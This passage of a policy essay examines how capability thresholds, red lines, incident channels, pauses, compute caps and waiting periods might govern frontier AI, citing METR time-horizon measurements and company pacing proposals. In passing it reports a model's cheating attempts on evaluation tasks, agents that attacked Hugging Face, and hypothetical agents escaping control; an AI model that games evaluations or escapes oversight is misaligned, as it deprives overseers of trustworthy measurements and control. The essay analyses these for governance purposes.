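Suppose a company wants to use the horizon as a tripwire. Danger begins when a model's true horizon reaches *D* hours. The response takes *L* months, the horizon doubles every *d* months, and a reading may be too low by a factor of *E*. A reading of *T* hours could then mean a true horizon of *E* × *T*, and by the time the response is ready the best models could have a horizon of *E* × *T* × 2^(*L*/*d*). To keep that figure from passing *D*, the company must set its trigger at or below

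T = D / (E × 2^(L/d))

The table uses illustrative values of *D* = 160 hours, *L* = 8 months and *E* = 2. A horizon of 160 hours is about a working month, but nobody has shown that danger begins there, and the right value would differ for each kind of harm. The last column rearranges the formula to give the time available for a response if the trigger were 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement.

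| Doubling time | Latest safe trigger | Response time with a 16-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 36 hours | 16 months |
| 4 months | 20 hours | 9 months |
| 89 days | 12 hours | 7 months |

The latest safe trigger is 36 hours if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and 20 hours if it doubles every four. Both are above 16 hours, so a company that chose either would be promising to act on a measurement nobody could make reliably. It could use 16 hours instead and act earlier than the formula requires. But if the horizon doubles every 89 days, even 16 hours is too late for an eight-month response.

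A 12-hour trigger lies within the measurable range, but readings near it are too uncertain to settle a dispute over whether a model has crossed it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but its true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Sol scored 11.3 hours under METR's standard method, which would have put it just below the trigger. If METR had discarded the cheating attempts, Sol would have exceeded all three triggers in the table. A company with a valuable product could therefore have avoided its obligation by defending the standard method.

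A trigger this cautious can also cause a false alarm. Under the assumptions behind the 12-hour trigger, the best models could have reached a 160-hour horizon by October 2026, eight months after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's agents were then completing slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. Even if an insider does in one hour what takes a contractor 5 to 18 hours, those tasks would be 10 to 72 hours long on METR's scale, still less than 160. A company that had acted in February would have done so earlier than necessary, at least for the danger of models taking over research like OpenAI's.

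Slow responses, such as securing model weights against the most capable thieves, require much earlier triggers. With *L* at 24 months and a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows 64-fold during the work, so the latest safe trigger falls to 75 minutes. OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. A company has to start a project that long based on a forecast instead of waiting for a measured trigger, and it then faces the usual objection to early restriction.

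*L* includes the delay before anyone publishes a measurement. METR's chart covers public models, but developers use new models internally before releasing them. If two months pass between a model's first internal use and METR's result, the trigger drops from 20 hours to 14.

The doubling time can also change while the company is responding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports one sign of the speed-up METR found at Anthropic. Scores on the company's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Naam notes that each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five points on Epoch AI's similar index. If that relationship held, faster growth in the index would mean more frequent doublings. If the doubling time shortened from four months to two just after the company set its trigger, the latest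 safe value for the trigger would fall from 20 hours to 5.

According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. If a company uses the time horizon to watch for runaway AI research, each reading will therefore give less warning as the danger gets closer, and a trigger based on past growth will tend to come too late.

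### Revising the measure and acting on it

METR can revise an indicator as it learns more, and it has done so repeatedly. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the first task suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the second. Claude Opus 4.5's was 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026 and about 4.9 hours after the March correction. If a contract had required new safeguards at five hours, the model would have passed the threshold in January and dropped back below it in March. The correction was routine for researchers, but a company that had delayed a product because of the January figure would have wanted compensation.

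Without a rigid trigger, METR can also set aside a reading that makes no sense, as it did with Sol, and weigh the horizon alongside other evidence. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement after considering the model's horizon, its similarity to earlier models and whether OpenAI had significantly changed how it was trained.

But no one has to act when the horizon rises. METR's notice of May 2026 meant that leading models had outgrown the suite, and no company responded to it. No one has to measure the horizon either. METR has limited capacity, and its tracker listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon. OpenAI's legal team had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR understood that the team was checking only for confidential information, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This arrangement would be much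 too weak if a measurement could stop a release.

Some companies combine the two approaches by placing a warning level below the level of concern. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. The company pairs these levels with early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold. When a model reaches the threshold, Google has to prepare its response, because that model or a successor might reach the critical level before the company next runs the tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for the first cybersecurity level without reaching the level itself, and Google reported that it had sped up its work on safeguards.

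An alert threshold makes it easier to choose between acting too early and too late, because preparing is less of a burden than halting and a false alarm does less harm. How much it helps depends on how far it is below the critical level. With *D* at 160 hours, *E* at 2 and a doubling time of four months, an alert that only has to give three months' warning before the next tests could be set at about 48 hours. If the safeguards take eight months to build, the alert has to be set at 20 hours. A company that sets the alert by its testing schedule will be warned in time to test again, but perhaps not in time to finish the safeguards. Google also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides how to respond.

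A firmer version would let an outside evaluator revise the alert threshold as knowledge improves, but only before it tests a model. The evaluator would also decide in advance how to score cheating, so that nobody could choose among results of 11, 71 and 270 hours after seeing the consequences of each. If a model became too capable for the test to measure, the developer would have to prepare as though the model had crossed the alert threshold, much as Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous ability. Claude Mythos Preview would have triggered this rule in May 2026. The rule would give developers a reason to fund longer tasks, because they could show that a model was below the threshold only with a test suite that could still measure it.

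## Red lines agreed between states

A company's threshold doesn't bind its rivals, and a national law applies only to developers who do business in that country. Some campaigners therefore want governments to agree on limits that apply everywhere. On 22 September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to coincide with the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on clear, verifiable and enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign defines these as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

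### What the campaign asked for

More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed the call at its launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. By mid-2026 the campaign listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations as supporters, but no government had signed. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Chinese supporters include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

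The organisers imagine a treaty that each country would write into its own law, with licences and audits for advanced models. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. The organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But inspectors would have to infer a model's abilities from tests, which is less direct than counting a stockpile.

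The signed text lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but does not specify any red lines. The campaign gives ten examples on its website but endorses none of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easy to sign, but a government that wanted to comply would not know what to forbid.

Governments responded mostly by attending meetings. The campaign reports contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in its first six months. Workshop participants came from the European Union, Britain, India, Japan and elsewhere, and they repeatedly arrived at the same six subjects, including help with weapons, loss of control and offensive hacking. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Their account of the period mentions a workshop during the summit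 but no endorsement.

President Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By late November, a binding agreement that included the leading AI power looked unachievable before the deadline.

### Whether agreement can make a line obvious

Critics say that most of the examples are not red lines. Crossing a red line is normally visible to everyone and sets off a strong response. But models improve gradually at tests of self-replication, and they already give some help with weapons and pose as people. A ban on AI that threatens a substantial share of jobs could be written in the same form, so the form doesn't separate good rules from bad ones. The critics also expect trouble later, because signatories may have had quite different rules in mind.

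Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French centre and helped to lead the campaign, accepts that limits on what models can do have a grey area. But he argues that governments can create a focal point where none exists by agreeing on a limit, defining a test for it and enforcing the result. Aviation and nuclear safety rely on numerical limits that could have been ten times higher or lower, and he thinks having a limit matters more than its exact value. A technical body could write and update the tests, so the treaty could stay general.

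Segerie is right that an arbitrary line can work. The European compute threshold of 10^25 operations is arbitrary, and everyone knows where it is. But France and Germany soon wanted it raised, and nothing about the number itself gave its defenders a reason to keep it there. An agreed limit lasts only while the parties trust whoever measures it. If a technical body can also rewrite the tests, states are agreeing to obey that body, which is a much larger concession than accepting a general sentence about weapons.

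This problem affects some of the ten examples much more than others. The table gives rough judgements based on the campaign's wording.

| Proposed prohibition | Clarity | Could outsiders see a breach? | Crossed by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | High for the launch decision, lower for advice to commanders | Hardly, since states keep these systems secret | No known case |
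| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Medium, because "meaningful" invites argument | Rarely, since one weapon may work with or without an operator | Hard to tell |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Medium | Partly, through cameras and contracts | Yes, for surveillance |
| Posing as a human without disclosure | High | Yes in tests, less so in private messages | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material and manipulation of minors | High for the material, low for manipulation | Partly | Yes |
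| Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | Low | Trials can measure the ability, but campaigns can stay hidden | Not established |
| Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Medium, depending on "uncontrolled" | Fairly well, through hacking tests | Arguable |
| Deploying AI that facilitates weapons of mass destruction | Low, because "facilitates" has no minimum | Slowly, through uplift studies | Arguable |
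| AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without authorisation | High for copying, low for improvement | Only if developers give testers access | Arguable |
| AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | High on a developer's own computers, low for published weights | Partly, through drills | Arguable |

The nuclear line comes closest to Schelling's "no gas", and the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the nuclear line is also one of the hardest to check. The wording leaves much more room for argument on the dangers that most concern AI developers. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 past its threshold for helping with known chemical and biological weapons, and sold it with safeguards. Whether that crosses the weapons line depends on whether one judges the model with or without its safeguards.

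The OECD post describes self-replication as easier to define than "power-seeking", because copying involves identifiable actions. That is true of copying, but the example red line also covers AI that significantly improves itself without explicit human authorisation. A company could authorise its models to help build their successors, so Anthropic could declare its threshold for automated research met in November 2026 without crossing this line. The shutdown line, by contrast, may be too broad. Read strictly, it might forbid publishing the weights of any capable model, since nobody can switch off every copy.

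Limits on behaviour are meant to be stricter than limits on use. A ban on using AI for surveillance restricts people, whereas a behavioural red line requires a model that won't cross it even when ordered to. The OECD post would require developers to prove this before deployment, but concedes that for many current language models they probably can't, because the models' workings are opaque, they learn by imitating people, and users keep finding ways round their protections. Applied literally, the requirement would keep many of today's models off the market. The post accepts this, arguing that the required level of safety shouldn't depend on what developers can achieve. That position is consistent, but it makes a red line nearly equivalent to a halt on development, which the countries with the largest AI industries have the most reason to refuse.

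The campaign also cites OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" of Critical models as an emerging red line. But the instruction lets OpenAI continue development once it judges its own safeguards adequate, as it did with Astra. A treaty that copied the instruction would contain the same exception.

### Sharing plans before an emergency

Even a clear red line does not settle what everyone should do after someone crosses it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that company policies neglect this because they assume prevention will work. Each policy states when one company will add safeguards or stop, but a cloud provider, hospital or rival cannot learn from it how that company would respond to a shared emergency. In Mengesha's example, a model escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself, and everyone is unsure how serious the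 situation is.

He thinks companies underinvest in joint preparation because the benefits spread across society, while the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Vague plans also leave managers more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. In climate cooperation experiments he cites, players could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. When they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

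Mengesha wants AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies to exchange their if-then plans beforehand, including the reasoning that leads from a warning to an action. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and for each one, every participant would file what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would check the filings for gaps and incompatible plans, and drills would test the plans. Sensitive filings could be shared only among participants.

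An example with invented numbers shows why this could help. Suppose a response works only if three companies all stop a certain kind of work, and each will stop only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that both others will. If a company thinks each rival has a 70% chance of stopping, independently of the other, it estimates a 49% chance that both will stop, so it continues the work. If the filed plans raise its estimate to 90% for each rival, the chance that both will stop rises to 81%, and the company stops.

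The precedents come from fields where people expect some failures. The IAEA's scale for nuclear incidents gives countries common terms for describing an event's severity. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain disease threats within a set time. In the United States, designated agencies keep standing channels with the owners of critical infrastructure in each sector. These arrangements all set in advance who contacts whom. Mengesha concedes that they took decades to develop and that harms from AI are harder to categorize.

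The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests a modest use for such a registry. With a common plan, every AI company could have known to check its test runs as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the attack, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

A company may file a plan that it cannot or will not carry out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing, and requiring bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act. Someone would still have to decide whether the trigger had been met, but the company would not make that decision if it were left to the registry or a court. Mengesha considers a global scheme unrealistic for now and would start with single countries, pairs of allies or groups of companies whose procedures could later fit together.

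### Agreements that wait for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that the major powers will accept binding limits before something goes badly wrong. They argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training. They recommend drafting agreements now and bringing them into force once a crisis creates the political will.

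Negotiators would settle the agreement's scope, main obligations and technical language before an emergency arose. They would write it in modules so that governments could choose the parts that fitted the emergency, such as a financial failure or a biological attack. They could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and sovereignty, until the agreement entered into force. Crossing a red line agreed beforehand would trigger particular steps, such as reporting a threat from an AI-designed biological weapon.

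The paper's model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases under the Montreal Protocol. A full American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to agree, which sped up the final deal. Kigali is good evidence for preparing a draft in advance but weaker evidence for relying on a crisis, because the paper attributes the draft's adoption to political alignment rather than a sudden disaster.

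Only some past crises have led to lasting international change. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments strengthened bank regulation and created the Financial Stability Board. The harm had hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks already had the power to respond. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reformed its own cyber response, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 was far more deadly and still produced few lasting international arrangements, as governments argued over its origins and competed for vaccines even though the health regulations that Mengesha admires were in force throughout.

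An AI disaster could easily resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis. One company's model might harm one country, and that country's government might suspect an attack. Other governments might blame the company and see no reason to restrict their own companies. A treaty drafted in advance would not remove that disagreement.

Waiting for harm also gives up the main advantage of a capability threshold, which is the chance to act before anyone gets hurt. The trigger for Schelling's garrison in Berlin also involved deaths, but the threat was meant to persuade Soviet leaders never to set it off. Nobody chooses an accident, so a treaty that activates after one deters very little. The first disaster may also be irreversible, particularly if it involves a pathogen or published weights. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge some of this by calling their approach "explicitly second-best".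 Governments could act earlier if the agreement also took effect after a serious near miss, such as agents escaping a test and breaking into another company's systems. They would have to agree on what counts as a near miss, which is easier than defining a dangerous capability but leaves room to play an incident down.

### A channel for warnings between Washington and Beijing

The most concrete step between the two leading AI powers came on 25 September 2026, when the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, in wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American version calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

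In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the countries were still establishing it. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually matter more for red lines than the channel, because countries that agree on a limit also need to agree on how to test whether a model has crossed it.

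The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash might all qualify, and each would require different officials.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi's more general remark that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails. He said they had not discussed definitions when asked what those guardrails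 would be, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

A channel for warnings could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could stop it from retaliating. But Washington would first have to know what had happened. In July, a government relying on OpenAI for that information could hardly have warned anyone before the company had identified its own agents.

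The announced terms do not even commit either country to using the channel. California, by contrast, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A firm duty to notify would be an improvement, but a government could fulfil it by sending a message and then let the company keep running the same agents. Because it leaves the government's options open, such a duty is easier to accept than a duty to act, but it also restrains the government much less. A duty to act might require the government to have the agents shut down within a fixed number of hours and to let the other side verify the shutdown. The two countries would first need to agree on what counts as an incident. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

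## Halts, compute caps and waiting periods

Some researchers and campaigners want to stop or slow AI development before any model crosses a dangerous threshold, rather than wait for an incident to trigger a duty to act. By late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies had taken up a mild version of this idea, and people were debating what a slowdown should limit.

### Proposals to stop first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no laboratory paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers how to control dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that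 purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair criticism of what researchers could have learned in six months, but the letter also asked for time to write rules, which doesn't require a capable model.

Later proposals have no fixed end date. Plan S, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computation used to train models and bans research towards superintelligence. Members would enforce it by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes the aim as an international ban until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely.

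Westover was writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A as an international effort to control when models above a given level of ability appear, as part of a wider package of policies. Under Plan A, governments reach an agreement with each other before they seriously regulate their own companies. By August 2026 the group thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation.

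*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes how a halt could work. American companies would halt AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, while the government tried to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

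Three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, would limit the chips instead. Under their "hardwired pause", states would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run approved models. A manufacturer can build a model's design and weights into a chip, which then runs that model quickly but is impractical for training another. States would phase out the old chips as factories produced more of the new ones, and customers would keep the models they already had.

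States could enforce this because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on very few companies. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML relies on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Someone training a small model on one computer might never be caught, but training a model far beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

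The authors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If a forbidden training run needs 300,000 chips today and efficiency improves by half each year, the same run will need about 5,200 chips after ten years (300,000 ÷ 1.5¹⁰). If efficiency triples each year, which is at the low end of the estimates for recent years, the run will need about five chips. Progress would presumably slow once researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

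They also argue that states would have reason to keep the agreement because the game repeats. If the earlier payoffs of 4 for pausing together, 5 for racing alone and 2 when everyone races are yearly, a state that cheats gets 5 a year until the others notice and 2 a year after that. If it values each year at 80% of the one before, cheating beats pausing only if it stays hidden for at least five years, and monitors have a good chance of finding hundreds of thousands of chips in that time. But the calculation assumes that the others can still punish the cheat when they find out. A government that expected the first very powerful model to give it a permanent advantage wouldn't worry about punishment in later years.

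The paper acknowledges that policymakers may lack the patience for this, that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and that the developers of approved models could become monopolists. Its one concession to science is to keep some training chips in internationally governed "preserves" for declared, open research.

### From pausing to pacing

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing development on purpose without necessarily stopping it. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support, which was easier than supporting a halt would have been.

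Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. He divides the possibilities into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computation, that go into improving AI. Safety gates let development continue only once it has met a safety standard. Speed limits cap how much progress can be made in a given time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. He expects politicians to want some form of pacing soon, and fears that without a worked-out method they will do something blunt, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

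Input limits are popular because people can measure them and agree on them. In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues suggest that a company might have to use at least 70% of its computation to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether each piece of research really concerned safety. A company would be unlikely to include its best ideas for more capable models in that research, because publishing them would give them to its rivals. The same paper describes a complete temporary halt as the simplest case, in which companies use 100% of their computation to serve customers.

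felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a hard cap on research computation with a progressive tax below it, and a further cap on any single training run in case companies evade the first. The cap is meant for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a model acting against its developers' intentions, and the tax for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt.

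Leicht thinks such limits are fairly easy to game. A company could train on its customers' conversations, so that computation counted as customer service also improved the next model. It could also move research to a subsidiary or a friendly cloud provider, so the auditors would need to see everything the company runs.

A cap may also slow progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in ability takes multiplicatively more computation. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up three quarters of its computation falls back by only 0.6 of a step (log₁₀ 4). ChinaTalk uses this to reassure Americans that a cap would shrink their lead over China only a little, but the same arithmetic is a drawback for anyone who wants a cap in order to slow AI down.

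### The case against safety gates

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the risks of one tier of ability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing. OpenAI did not explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

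It proposed to measure ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct piece a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Suppose one model gives a certain word a one-in-16 chance, for a perplexity of 16. If another laboratory splits the same word into two pieces and its model gives each a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4, even though both models predicted the word equally well. A tier defined by perplexity would need a common text and a common way of splitting it into pieces.

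Westover published his objections to safety gates the same day. The gates he objects to require a company to halt unless it can convince outside auditors, through a safety case, that a model will not cause harm or escape control.

He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. Any trigger has this lead-time problem, and a regulator can respond in the same way, by setting the gate earlier.

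Westover's point about theft applies to gates that cover only whether a model is safe to deploy. Thieves could copy a company's methods and build the dangerous model even if the company never did. A broader gate can address part of this problem. The legislation Amodei proposed that day would let the government block internal training as well as release, and would require testers to attack the company's protection of its weights and secret methods. It would still miss the ideas that researchers find in ordinary experiments, long before any model is powerful enough to need a safety case.

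Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model that could do great harm is safe. Safety cases will therefore rest on judgement, companies will press for approval, and he expects them to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Even fairly good auditors might not be enough. If they wrongly clear a dangerous model one time in five, the chance that at least one of five such models gets through is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). OpenAI's release of Astra supports his objection, since it went ahead even though one outside tester had been unable to draw a conclusion about the model's alignment.

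How this immaturity affects a gate depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a company may proceed unless auditors prove danger, nearly everything will pass. If the company has to prove safety and nobody knows how, nothing will pass and the gate becomes a halt. Westover grants that gates might pause development for too long, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first and would delay the benefits, but he treats this as the smaller problem. The same rule could let too much through or block too much, depending on whether the regulator interpreting it is lax or strict.

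Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful about gates. They think a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors, would be the best system if governments could run it well, because a company could go faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. Their example limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That compounds to about 11% a year (1 − 0.99¹²), whereas the limits in other industries on an accident that kills 1,000 people begin at one in a million a year. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but their choice of it suggests they think current risks are far above what anyone would normally tolerate.

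Westover also doubts that others will believe a company that promises to stop once the situation is dangerous. A company that gives something up to slow down now shows that it is serious. Anthropic's history supports his doubt, because the company withdrew its pledge to pause when it saw that the pledge might soon apply. But a halt now doesn't bind anyone later either. OpenAI's September pause was a real sacrifice, but it lasted only 11 days. A legal gate that somebody else controls is a stronger commitment, in Schelling's sense, than a voluntary halt. Westover has a stronger argument when he says that a gate could shut unexpectedly, leaving too little time to negotiate with other countries.

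He prefers rules that don't require a judgment about safety. One option would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Another would ban the use of any model made after January 2026 for that purpose. A third would cap research compute at 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or at zero.

### Amodei's two essays

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next ones. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one in that attack, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet by turning its computers into a network the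 agents controlled.

He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers finally had models worth studying. He proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

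Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. The law would require risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses a new frontier model, mandatory outside testing, and embedded evaluators. It would also let an agency block models that are too capable for their safeguards. Unlike Westover and Lifland, Amodei prefers such blocks to compute caps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied.

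The new element was a legal waiting period during which a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not help to improve later ones. The period would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei describes the use of AI to improve AI as a spectrum, from models that write code for filtering data to models that build their own successors with no human involvement. He considers the latter dangerous for any company to attempt, and proposes the waiting period to set a limit short of that point. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

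Anthropic then adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work is allowed. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, so that it would have an extra six weeks or more to protect the weights better and work on the model's alignment. Amodei stressed that no incident had caused the delay, and said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continued. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists further steps, including moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work and pausing the general release of new frontier models until the company gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

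The delay was not a response to a threshold either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a decision to postpone pretraining by more than a month, two weeks before the company declared its threshold for automated research met. The delay is therefore an early restriction, and the company can change its length at will.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides what counts as safety work during the 14 days. The author still believes something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check both measures in principle, and Anthropic had begun working with some. But what the public learns from them depends on what they are free to publish, and Anthropic had recently kept METR from publishing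 some of its forecasts.

### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project model's predictions for each measure, using two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Main assumption |
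|---|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | In force from January 2027 and applied to every small improvement |
| Anthropic's 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | Kept up throughout the period of rapid progress |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days, for dangerous abilities in general | – | Other research continues |

These are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland calls the assumption about small improvements generous and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The order of the results is still informative: the six-week pretraining delay, which made the headlines, has the smallest effect, and a short wait repeated for every model has a larger total effect. This is presumably because researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the postponed run then benefits from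 them.

A simple calculation shows why a waiting period works like a control rod. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the ability *C* of the best model that researchers may use, and that they may use a model only after a wait of *W* months. Then

C′(t) = a × C(t − W)

and ability grows exponentially at a rate *r* that satisfies r = a × e^(−rW). If ability would double every four months with no wait, a wait of 14 days stretches the doubling time to 4.3 months, and a wait of 75 days stretches it to 5.5. If it would double every month, 14 days stretches that to 1.3 months and 75 days to 2.2. The same wait therefore costs a slow process little and cuts the speed of a very fast one by more than half. Real research also depends on people and on computation, so the true effect would be weaker, but this helps to explain why the legal period delays the later milestone by more than its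 own length.

Häggström (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the 14 days with a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Claude come before a model that Anthropic can no longer stop, the waits add up to 84 days. He assumes no progress during the waits, so 84 days is closer to an upper limit, and the AI Futures estimates are well below it. His main objection is moral. Amodei thinks a longer wait would be right but will not adopt it unless competitors have to do the same, while Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

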